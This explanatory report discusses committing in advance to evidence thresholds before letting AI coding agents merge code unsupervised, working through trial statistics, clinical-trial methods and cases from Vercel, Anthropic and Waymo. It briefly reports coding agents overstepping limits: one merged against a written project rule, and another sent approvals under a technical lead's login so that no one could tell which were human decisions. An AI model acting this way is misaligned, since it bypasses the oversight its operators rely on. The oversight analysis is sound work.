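# Committing in advance to evidence thresholds for expanding an AI system's autonomy

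## What is being decided: autonomy, evidence and thresholds

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and edits software after a person gives it a task. Suppose a company uses one every day, and an engineer reads and approves each change before it is merged (added to the shared code). The company is now considering whether to let the agent merge its changes without an engineer's approval. It could try this for a month and see how people feel about it, or it could write down, before the trial begins, which result would justify the permission and which would rule it out. An evidence threshold is a finding that people specify in this way, before they know the results, to settle a stated decision.

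Companies are already making such decisions. In March 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released an AI code reviewer that could comment on changes but not approve them. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* called approval "still a human call". By September the code-hosting service GitHub let projects count its AI reviewer's approval towards their merge rules. The setting is off by default, and administrators choose which projects and file paths it covers, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). In November the open-source project PyTorch let an AI reviewer approve its maintainers' changes, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

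The fullest public account of such a decision is probably Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) Vercel, a web-hosting company, had a language model label each change as high or low risk and let an agent approve the low-risk ones. During the trial, 671 changes were merged without human review, and engineers later undid none of them.

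### Autonomy as a permission

Autonomy means how far a system may act without a person approving each step. People grant it and can take it back. It is separate from capability, which is what the system is able to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, build a five-level scale on this separation and define each level by the role it leaves to the user:

- An operator plans the work and makes the decisions, and the agent helps on request.
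- A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent, and can take over its work at any point.
- A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and carries out the work, and can redirect the agent only by asking.
- An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck, lacks a password or needs sign-off on a consequential action.
- An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing more.

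The engineer who signs off each merge is an approver. If the agent may merge alone, the engineer becomes an observer for that action. The same agent can have different levels of autonomy for different work. Vercel's engineers, for example, became close to observers for styling changes but remained approvers for changes to logins and payments. So a permission has to name the actions it covers as well as the agent.

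An AI system can be allowed much less autonomy than it is capable of. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that ExxonMobil deliberately runs below their technical limit. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could do this unsupervised, but a person approves its consequential actions because a careless repair can corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company allows it only to advise because nobody can undo a wrong equipment size once the part is down the well. Capability sets the maximum autonomy, and how far below it the company stays depends on how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and who is prepared to answer for it.

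Autonomy is harder to separate from capability when measuring it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, finds that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability tests. Feng, McDonald and Zhang object to this, but their own proposed test still partly relies on capability. An evaluator lets the agent attempt some tasks alone, then adds human help a step at a time until the agent reaches a set success rate. The evaluator then assigns a level based on how much help the agent needed, with level five for an agent that succeeds alone. This shows how much freedom the agent could use, but not whether anyone should grant it.

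A permission also needs more than a written rule to enforce it. *Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) describes a software project with a written rule that agents never merge. On 24 September an agent merged a change. Four days later Grazier turned the rule into a server setting, and no agent has merged since.

### Permission thresholds and capability thresholds

AI policy already uses if-then commitments to tie decisions to findings in advance. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, gives the general form: if an AI model has capability X, its developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, delaying release or further development if necessary. In the primer's main example, X is the ability to advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Y is a reliable way to stop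 users from getting such advice, and enough security to keep terrorists from stealing the model.

Committing in advance is appealing partly because people can agree on the rule while they disagree about the facts. Someone who expects an AI system to gain a dangerous ability next year can sign the same commitment as someone who thinks it never will. Enthusiasts and sceptics of a coding agent should also be able to agree on a rule for expanding its autonomy, provided they agree on the test before they see the score.

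X is an example of a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards, such as monitoring, access limits and security. The company with the coding agent needs a permission threshold, an evidence threshold that a system must meet before people give it more autonomy. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) propose a ladder of permission thresholds for coding agents, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. For instance, independent checks would have to confirm at least 95% of the tasks an agent marks as complete before agents could build on one another's work. In the 45 real working sessions they analysed, the figure was 42%.

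Under the two kinds of threshold, the same high score can support opposite decisions. Suppose the agent completes long software tasks without help nine times in ten. The engineer deciding about merges has a reason to grant it more freedom. But the score might also oblige the developer to add safeguards, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Feng, McDonald and Zhang point out, have used the ability to complete certain multi-step tasks alone, including AI research, as a threshold for risk. The engineer wants to know how reliably the agent does its assigned job, while the people responsible for the safety policy want to know the worst the model could do if someone misused it or its behaviour went wrong. A developer could sensibly let the agent merge code alone and tighten access to the underlying model at the same time.

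Missing or poor evidence also affects the two kinds of threshold differently. If nobody runs a test, a permission threshold leaves the engineer approving every merge, whereas a capability threshold leaves the model without extra safeguards. The convenient result is a high score for permission but a low one for capability. The Carnegie Endowment primer warns that a model can look weak because testers prompted it badly, or strong because it had memorised similar tasks. The first error would keep a dangerous model under a capability threshold, and the second would put an unreliable agent over a permission threshold.

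### The parts of a commitment

Agreeing on a numerical threshold commits people to little unless they also agree on what the agent gains by passing, who takes the measurement and when, and what happens afterwards. Vercel's trial is a good test of this full list because the company set conditions before the trial began.

| Part | What people write down beforehand | Vercel's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Permission at stake | The actions the agent may take without approval | Approve low-risk changes in one repository |
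| Measurement | What to count, and on which work | Reverts, rollbacks of released versions, team sentiment |
| Number | The value that settles the decision | Stop above 5.1% reverts or 7.2 rollbacks a week; no figure for sentiment |
| Dates of testing | When people look at the data, and when the trial ends | Three phases; no published end date or sample size |
| Judge | Who decides whether the agent has passed | The company itself, with advice from its head of governance, risk and compliance |
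| Consequence of failing | What happens to the permission | The experiment ends |
| Rule for amendment | Who may change the terms, and on what grounds | None published |
| Rule for withdrawal | What would end the permission later | Weekly monitoring; no published figure that would end it |

Vercel was clear about what would stop the trial but much less clear about what would count as success. For example, its classifier had to meet accuracy thresholds before engineers saw the labels, but the company gives no figures for them. Intercom, a customer-service software company, set out to learn whether AI review could match or beat human review. It ran a pilot of just over 100 changes, none of which were reverted, and now lets AI approve more than 19% of changes with no human reviewer. Its account, *AI is approving our pull requests*, is even less specific than Vercel's and gives no figure that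 would have counted against the idea.

The rule for withdrawing autonomy is probably the easiest part to forget, because people are satisfied once the trial has gone well. Khan and K S would demote an agent automatically when a measure no longer meets its threshold, as might happen after a model upgrade. Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest "autonomy certificates", issued by an outside body, that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and working environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again.

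### Bars that move and bars that nothing fails

A team can defeat its commitment by changing the threshold after seeing the results. For example, it sets a limit of 3% reverts, the trial ends at 4%, somebody notices that a holiday week distorted the figures, and the team raises the limit to 5%. The reason may be a good one, but people who already know the result can nearly always find a reason to change the threshold, so it no longer constrains them.

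A milder version is a threshold that first appears alongside a result that meets it. Vercel calculates from its 671 changes that the true revert rate is at most about 0.6%, "well below our 1% safety threshold". The 1% is not among the stop conditions that Vercel says it fixed beforehand. Vercel may well have chosen it early, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

The opposite failure is a threshold so low or vague that any plausible result would meet it. Vercel's limit of 5.1% was three times the repository's normal revert rate of 1.7%. Low-risk changes that went through human review were reverted 0.39% of the time. If the limit applied to the whole repository, and unreviewed changes made up 58% of the total, engineers would have had to revert a little over 6% of the unreviewed changes to reach it, about sixteen times the rate for reviewed low-risk changes. That limit is reasonable for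 an emergency brake, but it would have been a very weak test of whether the agent deserved the permission. The actual result, no reverts, would have passed a much stricter test.

A threshold can be weak because of how it is measured. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an article by the technical writer Bala Priya C, whose rule is to promote an agent for a type of action once people approve about 95% of its proposals unmodified. The guide notes that this figure is "stated, not measured". How easily an agent reaches it depends on the reviewers. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When the company slipped one plainly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% of them caught it. If reviewers approved every safe command and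 caught only 13.6% of dangerous ones, an agent could propose something dangerous one time in three and still exceed 95% approval.

### False passes and false fails

Even an honest team with a sensible threshold will sometimes make the wrong decision, because a trial is only a sample of the agent's work. An agent that breaks something once in fifty merges will, more often than not, get through thirty merges without incident. A good agent may look worse than it is because its two hardest tasks came in the first week. Granting autonomy to a system that does not meet the required standard is a false pass, and withholding it from one that does is a false fail. Statisticians call the corresponding mistakes type I and type II errors. With a fixed amount of evidence, a stricter threshold makes false passes rarer and false fails more common. Reducing both takes more or better evidence.

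A false pass does obvious harm because faulty code reaches customers. People tend to notice a false fail less. Before Vercel's trial, changes waited an average of 29 hours between being ready for review and merging, and engineers approved more than half of all changes without comment.

Delay may not be the only drawback of requiring human approval, which is not necessarily safer. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that most testers let through. The testers worked in an artificial environment and might have been more careful with their own code. But if the result holds even roughly in real work, insisting on manual approval would allow more harm than the automated check.

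### How autonomy grows when nobody sets a threshold

Claude Code originally required users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Individual users may have had good reasons, but the increase was gradual and not based on a common test.

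Newer users interrupted the agent in 5% of its turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), and more experienced users in around 9%, which suggests that many had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the move away from approving each step may also come from people gradually adjusting a cautious default setting to their taste. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been keener on automation from the start.

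Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of turns at the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Better models do not seem to explain all of this growth, because Anthropic observes that it was smooth, and one would expect a jump at each model release if capability were the only cause.

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default, so new sessions on several plans now start in "auto mode", in which an automated check replaces most requests for approval. The company had considerable evidence for the change, including the experiment with paid testers. Its stated standard was that auto mode should be at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. But its announcement gives no margin or minimum score fixed before the tests, so it is hard to say which results would have led the company to keep the old default.

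Autonomy can also grow without anyone being able to say afterwards who allowed it. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines a London fintech start-up where every merge into the main code needed approval from someone other than the author. The team made 263 merges in two weeks of October 2026. In 71 of them, the only valid approval was in the technical lead's name, but a coding agent had sent it using the lead's login. Manji, who was the technical lead, could not tell from the records which of those approvals reflected a human decision.

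Other fields and AI companies have ways to settle such questions in advance. Before researchers in an adaptive clinical trial see the data, they write down which changes they may make as results arrive and the rules for making them. When the US Food and Drug Administration authorises a medical device with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), it also authorises a list of later changes that the maker may carry out without a new application. In a scaling policy, an AI company publishes the capability thresholds at which it will strengthen its safeguards.

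## How the number is chosen and how much evidence it takes

A threshold should reflect what the two possible mistakes would cost. For the coding agent, let q be the probability that it is unsafe, L the loss from letting an unsafe agent merge alone, and B the benefit from letting a safe one do so. If engineers go on approving every merge, nothing changes, so that option counts as zero. Granting autonomy has an expected loss of q × L and an expected benefit of (1 − q) × B, and it is worth doing when

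q × L < (1 − q) × B, which is the same as q < B / (B + L).

Suppose the agent would make 10,000 merges a year, each skipped review would save $10, and each serious fault that a reviewer would have caught costs $50,000. For simplicity, assume there are only two kinds of agent: a good one that causes such a fault once in 10,000 merges, and a bad one that causes one in 1,000. Skipping reviews would save $100,000 a year with either agent. The good agent would cause an average of one fault a year, for a net gain of $50,000, and the bad agent would cause ten, for a net loss of $400,000. The company should therefore grant the permission only if q, the probability that the agent is bad, is below 50,000/450,000, or about 11%. Engineers who think q is 30% face an expected loss of $120,000 against an expected benefit of $35,000, so they should keep approving merges until they have better evidence.

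The cost of a fault can make testing pointless. At $100,000 a fault, the good agent would only break even, so no test result could justify the permission. The company might reduce the cost to $5,000 by releasing changes gradually and reversing bad ones automatically, and then even the bad agent would save more than it cost. So a team should check whether it could make faults cheaper before it collects thousands of test results.

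### Counting clean trials

If an agent fails each task with probability p, it gets through n independent tasks without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The company chooses the failure rate p that it wants to rule out and the chance a of a false pass that it will accept. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to a and taking logarithms gives the length of the trial:

n = ln(a) / ln(1 − p).

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and a 5% chance of a false pass, n is 2,995 tasks, all of them clean.

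A shortcut called the rule of three puts n at roughly 3/p, because the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The rule also works backwards, so after n clean trials one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Drug-safety specialists use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule is less accurate when n is very small. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the exact limit after 20 clean robot trials as 13.9%, compared with 15% from the rule, so a robot that has never failed in 20 attempts could still fail about one time in seven.

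The roughly 100 clean changes in Intercom's trial are compatible with a true revert rate of up to 3%, and the 671 in Vercel's with a rate of up to about 0.45%. (Vercel's own figure of 0.6% probably comes from a slightly stricter calculation.) Vercel's reviewed changes had a revert rate of 0.39%. To show with 95% confidence that unreviewed changes were no worse, Vercel would have needed 767 clean merges, about a hundred more than it had.

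The 5% in these calculations is the chance that a bad agent passes. People often misread it as the chance that an agent that has passed is bad, which also depends on what they had reason to believe beforehand. In the example, a good agent completes 2,995 tasks without a fault 74% of the time, so a pass is about 15 times as likely from a good agent as from a bad one. Engineers who started with a 30% suspicion that the agent was bad should lower it to about 3%, well under the 11% limit. About 1,370 clean tasks would have been enough for them. A sceptic who started at 90% should come down only to 38% and still refuse. Satisfying the sceptic would take about 4,750 clean tasks, which a team that includes one would benefit from knowing before the trial.

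### The cost in false fails

The good agent passes the 2,995-task test only 74% of the time, so the company would wrongly reject it about one time in four. Allowing one or two failures makes this mistake less likely, but the trial must then be longer to keep the bad agent's chance of passing at 5%.

| Failures allowed | Tasks needed | Chance of passing at 1 fault in 10,000 | Chance of passing at 1 fault in 2,000 |
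|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 92% | 31% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 97% | 39% |

A team can also use the costs of the two errors to choose between these tests. If it puts the chance of a good agent at 70%, it would lose about $9,100 on average from false fails under the strictest rule (70% of 26% of $50,000) and about $2,900 if it allows one failure. Allowing one failure takes 1,747 more tasks, so the longer trial is worth running if each extra task costs less than about $3.50. The team has to choose the rule beforehand, because extending a trial after a failure gives the agent a second chance to pass and makes a false pass more likely.

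The last column shows the risk of testing against too generous a limit. The break-even rate in the example is one fault in 5,000 merges. An agent that causes one fault in 2,000 would lose the company $150,000 a year, but it has a fair chance of passing any of these tests. Keeping every loss-making agent's chance of passing at or below 5% would take about 15,000 tasks without a fault, and the good agent would then fail 78% of the time. Allowing some failures would help, but the trial would have to be even longer.

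A threshold takes far more evidence to test when the system's true performance is close to it. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying control software that has learned by trial and error, needs only about 45 runs without a failure to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. The number grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches 5%. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) found the same pattern when certifying which of several actions gives an agent the best chance of recovering from an error. When the best action was 40 percentage points better than the alternative, 128 runs of each were enough to certify it 97.9% of the time. When the gap was 6 points, even 512 runs of each were almost never enough. Real gaps in such experiments are typically 5 to 10 points, and current evaluations are far too small to resolve them. A team that expects its agent to be only slightly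 better than the threshold should plan for a long trial or accept that the result will probably be inconclusive.

### Why counting fails for rare disasters

The standard example is driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the clean-trial formula, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

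That case requires the fewest miles because it assumes no deaths. If the cars did kill people, but at a rate 20% below that of human drivers, demonstrating the improvement would take about 5 billion miles, and the test would still miss it half the time. To reduce the chance of missing it to 20%, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. If the cars were only 5% safer, it would need to drive 215 billion miles.

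Ten years later, one company, Alphabet's robotaxi subsidiary Waymo, has reached the smallest of these figures. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through the end of June 2026. Three months earlier it had reported just over 220 million, so it was adding about 50 million a quarter. 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026) cites Alphabet's chief executive as saying that the total had passed 300 million by late October.

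But those miles do not meet the 275-million-mile test, because they were not free of deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. This death counts because the human benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death allowed, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven enough to draw statistical conclusions about fatalities. At the pace of spring 2026, reaching 11 billion miles would take about half a century, although the fleet is growing. A much safer fleet would also need fewer miles. By the same formula, one with half the human death rate would need very roughly 1.1 billion.

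Counting does work for more common harms. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it takes 161 million miles to show a 20% reduction in reported injuries, and Waymo has driven well over that. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

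Outsiders can rarely make such a comparison for other companies. US rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* by IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by insurers. Tesla announced on 2 December 2026 that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included miles with a human supervisor. The Chinese service Apollo Go had driven 118 million miles without a driver by February, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data.

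Some safety researchers think Kalra and Paddock asked the wrong question, because engineers know more about a car than its mileage when they put it on the road. These critics start from the engineers' confidence before the car enters service and calculate how much safe driving should add to it. This is the same kind of reasoning as in the example of the sceptic, and it has the same weakness. One of these critics, writing on a mailing list in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on how confident the engineers were at the start.

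For the coding agent, the comparable disaster might be deleting the company's customer database. If the company would tolerate this once in a million merges, it needs 3 million clean merges, which would take 300 years at 10,000 a year. It could test the agent much faster in copies of its systems, but it would then have to show that the copies resembled the real ones. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) suggests a way round the problem for ordinary software. Sampling alone would take 3 billion clean runs to show that a program fails less than once in a billion runs. If a mathematical proof covers all but a tiny share of the possible inputs, the rest may be too small a share to matter, and the program then needs no further sampling. Nobody can prove much about a language model this way, but a company can prevent some failures outright. For example, if it gives the agent no password for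 the customer database, it doesn't need to test how often the agent would delete the database.

### Where the assumptions fail for AI agents

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, future tasks resemble the tested ones, and the system does not change. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI agents.

Tasks aren't independent when the same weakness affects many of them. An agent that misunderstands one company's login system will probably get every login task wrong, so the thirtieth clean task of the same kind provides much less evidence than the first. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for such groups. If the 2,995 tasks came in groups of 30, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide only as much evidence as about 770 independent tasks. The 95% limit on the failure rate would then be nearly 0.4%, about four times the intended 0.1%.

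Dependence can also make a clean record of dangerous-capability tests misleading. Developers often test whether an agent could complete a dangerous task by splitting it into steps and testing each one separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a four-step task in which each step was tried ten times without success. It calculates, at 97.5% confidence, how many attempts an agent could make in the real world before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%. The answer is 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Many agents can save files and notes between attempts, so the smaller figure may often be the relevant one. Even that figure holds only if the agent is never more likely to succeed in deployment than from the test's prepared starting points, whatever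 has happened so far, and the test cannot check this.

The second assumption is that future tasks resemble the tested ones, but granting the permission can change the tasks. Suppose one test task in 1,000 is a database migration (moving data from one structure to another), and the agent gets one migration in ten wrong. Migrations then cause only one failure per 10,000 tasks. Once the agent can merge alone, engineers give it more of the tedious work, and migrations rise to one task in 50. They now cause one failure per 500 tasks, twice the limit of 1 in 1,000, although the agent is no worse than before. Attackers can have a similar effect, since they look for the inputs that testers left out.

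The third assumption is hard to meet for anyone who uses a model that its developer keeps updating. At 10,000 merges a year, a trial of 2,995 takes more than three and a half months, so if the developer replaces the model every three months, no version completes the trial. Small changes count too. *Physical AI* notes that altering how often a robot's controller acts, or how much of the recent past it takes into account, changes the system under test. Waymo combines miles from successive software releases because dividing them would leave too few for reliable statistics. That is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect on safety, but the combined miles are weaker evidence about the software in the cars today.

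The formula is also correct only if reviewers notice every serious failure. If they catch only half, an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks appears to fail once in 2,000, and the clean trial has to double to about 5,990 tasks.

### When there is no defensible number

Developers of the most capable AI models face harms that have no record of past events and cannot be safely rehearsed. Nobody knows, for example, how often a model would help someone release a biological weapon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that established risk management usually uses explicit methods to set tolerable levels of risk, whereas AI developers mostly use capability thresholds as a stand-in, without stating the likelihood and severity of harm. Many of these thresholds are written in words rather than numbers. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety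 Frameworks* (2025), puts a model in its highest risk category if it would "uniquely enable" one of the company's threat scenarios.

There are good reasons to state a threshold in words rather than as a number. An invented probability can look more scientific than it is, and a team with a numerical target may concentrate on what it can count and neglect the rest. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can combine many kinds of evidence. Waymo uses one to decide whether new software is ready for release. It divides the possible hazards into types, sets acceptance criteria for them and assesses the evidence. After release, it uses crash statistics to check whether the process worked. The evidence in a safety case can include things that would take decades of driving to observe. For example, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona,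 in simulation. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

When a threshold is written in words, people can change how they interpret it without changing the text. For example, if a model gives a novice useful advice about a weapon, and a determined person might have found the same advice in a library, it is unclear whether the model "uniquely enables" an attack. A company that wants to release the model can say it does not, and an outsider would find it hard to show that the company has changed its standard. Developers also increasingly judge risk by how much a model adds to some baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that they choose different baselines. If the baseline is what competitors have already released, the acceptable level of risk rises whenever a competitor releases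 something more dangerous.

A threshold without a number still involves a judgement about acceptable risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capability thresholds can contain an unstated risk tolerance, and it recommends setting thresholds with a margin of safety for errors in estimating risk. In a test that relies on counting, such a margin increases the number of clean tasks required. A company that needs a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but tests for 1 in 3,000 to be safe, needs almost 9,000 clean tasks instead of 2,995.

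*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues for turning verbal thresholds into measurable probabilities of harm. Its method uses Bayesian networks, which break a risk into linked probabilities that analysts can revise as evidence arrives. Analysts who disagree can then see which link they dispute. But if most of the probabilities come from expert opinion, someone who dislikes the result can adjust several of them slightly, each for a plausible reason, and bring the overall estimate below the threshold. A numerical threshold is harder to evade than a verbal one only if it refers to something people can measure and they have fixed how to measure it.

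The company should set a numerical limit for the coding agent's ordinary faults, which it can count. It probably has to rely on a safety case for the risk of losing its customer data. It can make that case harder to adjust afterwards by writing down in advance which findings would defeat it. For instance, the company could hire outside testers for two weeks and agree not to grant the permission if any of them gets the agent to reveal a password.

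## Adaptive clinical trials: rules for acting on results as they arrive

The coding agent's trial of 2,995 merges would last more than three months, and somebody will reasonably want to see the results before it ends. If the agent is doing badly, the company should stop early, and if it is doing very well, engineers are spending time on unnecessary reviews. But each look is also a chance to declare success, so a bad agent is more likely to pass with five looks than with one, even if the threshold stays the same.

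Medical researchers have the same problem with more at stake, because some patients get the worse treatment for as long as a trial runs. For more than half a century, they have been working out how to examine results before a trial ends and how they may act on them.

### Why repeated looks break an honest threshold

Patients who take a drug that does nothing will still do slightly better or worse than patients who don't, by luck. Researchers usually measure the difference in standard errors (one standard error is the typical size of a difference that luck alone produces) and call it significant if it is beyond 1.96 in either direction. With one test at the end of the trial, a useless drug gives a significant result 5% of the time, which is a false positive, equivalent to a false pass.

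*Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969) calculates the chance of a false positive when researchers repeat a test at the 5% level as data come in and stop at the first significant result. The chance is 8% with two looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. Each extra look adds less than 5 percentage points because the looks share data, so a drug that looks useless at the third look will probably look useless at the fourth. But the chance keeps growing with every look. The difference between the groups fluctuates as patients join, and if the researchers keep looking for long enough, it is certain to cross the significance threshold eventually.

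The Coronary Drug Project, an American trial of heart drugs that began in the 1960s, came close to this mistake. In its early years, patients taking one of the drugs, clofibrate, died less often than those on placebo, and the difference crossed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance more than once. The committee watching the data let the trial continue. By the end, 25.5% of the clofibrate patients and 25.4% of the placebo patients had died.

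The coding agent's trial can go wrong in the same way. A bad agent, which causes one serious fault in 1,000 merges, has a 5% chance of passing each of three tests: 2,995 tasks with no fault, 4,742 with at most one, and 6,294 with at most two. Suppose the team plans to use the first test, extends the trial to the second when a fault turns up, and extends it to the third after another fault. The bad agent's chance of passing one of the three is then about 9%. Each extension sounds sensible, and the team can still truthfully say that the agent passed a test with a 5% error rate.

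### Stricter boundaries for planned looks

The simplest remedy is to require stronger evidence at every look at the data. Pocock (1977), in *Group Sequential Methods in the Design and Analysis of Clinical Trials*, calculated a constant boundary that keeps the total chance of a false positive at 5% for a given number of equally spaced looks. O'Brien and Fleming (1979), in *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials*, proposed a boundary that starts very strict and relaxes at each later look. For five looks, their boundary at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors.

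| Look | Share of the data | Pocock's boundary | Equivalent significance level | O'Brien and Fleming's boundary | Equivalent significance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 | 1.6% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 | 1.6% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 | 1.6% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 | 1.6% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 | 1.6% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

A trial with Pocock's boundary has to allow for 21% more patients than a trial with a single look to keep a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works as well as the researchers hope. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary requires only about 3% more. But if the drug does work that well, the trial will on average stop after about 68% of the patients a single-look trial would need with Pocock's boundary, and 75% with O'Brien and Fleming's.

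Under Pocock's boundary, a drug that finishes 2.2 standard errors ahead fails because the researchers checked the results four times along the way, even though it would have succeeded in an ordinary trial. This rarely happens with O'Brien and Fleming's boundary because its final value is so close to the ordinary 1.96, which is one reason many trials use boundaries like theirs.

An early success should also have to be overwhelming because stopping early limits what a trial can show. The International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree common standards, drafted a guideline on adaptive trials that the US Food and Drug Administration published for comment. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) notes that a trial that stops early provides less information about safety and about particular groups of patients. It says researchers should therefore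 delay the first look until they have followed enough patients for long enough to judge those things as well. Similarly, the company shouldn't consider an early pass until the coding agent has done a reasonable number of each kind of task, including rare ones such as database migrations.

Early stopping also exaggerates success, because a trial is most likely to stop when luck has made the results look unusually good. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early with 424 on the same questions that ran to the end. Where a full-length trial would show a treatment cutting risk by 20%, the early-stopped trials would typically show a cut of about 43%. Other statisticians accepted the direction of the bias but objected that this comparison overstates its size, because the full-length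 trials are the ones that did not get lucky early on. A company that ends its trial as soon as the results look good should expect the agent to do somewhat worse afterwards than it did in the trial.

### Spending an error budget

Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries assume a fixed number of evenly spaced looks. Real trials recruit faster or slower than planned, and committees meet when their members are free. Lan and DeMets (1983) solved this in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials* by dividing the 5% false-positive risk across the looks as data arrive. Before the trial, researchers write down a spending function, which states how much of the 5% they may have used by the time any given share of the data is in. At each look, they calculate how much more of the 5% has become available since the last look and set the boundary to use exactly that amount.

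The simplest function spends the 5% budget evenly as data come in. If the first look comes after 30% of the data, the researchers may spend 1.5%, so they stop if the result is significant at the 1.5% level. If the next comes at 50%, they have another 1% to spend, so they set the second boundary to give a useless drug a 1% chance of crossing it without having crossed the first. Other functions approximate the older boundaries. Halfway through a trial, a function resembling Pocock's has spent about 3.1 of the 5 percentage points, and one resembling O'Brien and Fleming's has spent about 0.3. Researchers can change the dates of the looks, but only for reasons unrelated to the results. Adding a look because the drug seems to be doing well can push the false positive rate above 5%.

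The same method fixes the coding agent's trial. The team could use half its 5% on a first look after 3,687 tasks, when the agent passes if it has caused no faults. It could use the other half on a second look after about 5,000 tasks, when the agent passes if it has caused at most one. A good agent, which causes one fault in 10,000 merges, passes this trial about 92% of the time, the same as in the single test that allows one fault. But 69% of the time it passes at the first look, about 1,000 tasks sooner than it could in the single test.

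### Stopping a trial that is going badly

Researchers can also plan to stop for futility, when a trial has become unlikely to succeed. They usually calculate the chance of reaching the threshold given the results so far, and stop if it falls below a limit they set in advance, such as 10%.

Suppose the company is running the 6,294-task test, which allows two faults, and the agent causes two in the first 2,000 tasks. It can still pass if it causes none in the remaining 4,294. A good agent would do this 65% of the time and a bad one about 1% of the time. But two faults so early are evidence that the agent is bad. Engineers who started with a 30% suspicion that it was bad should now be about 88% sure, which lowers the overall chance of passing to roughly 9%. If their rule is to stop when that chance falls below 10%, they would stop the test here.

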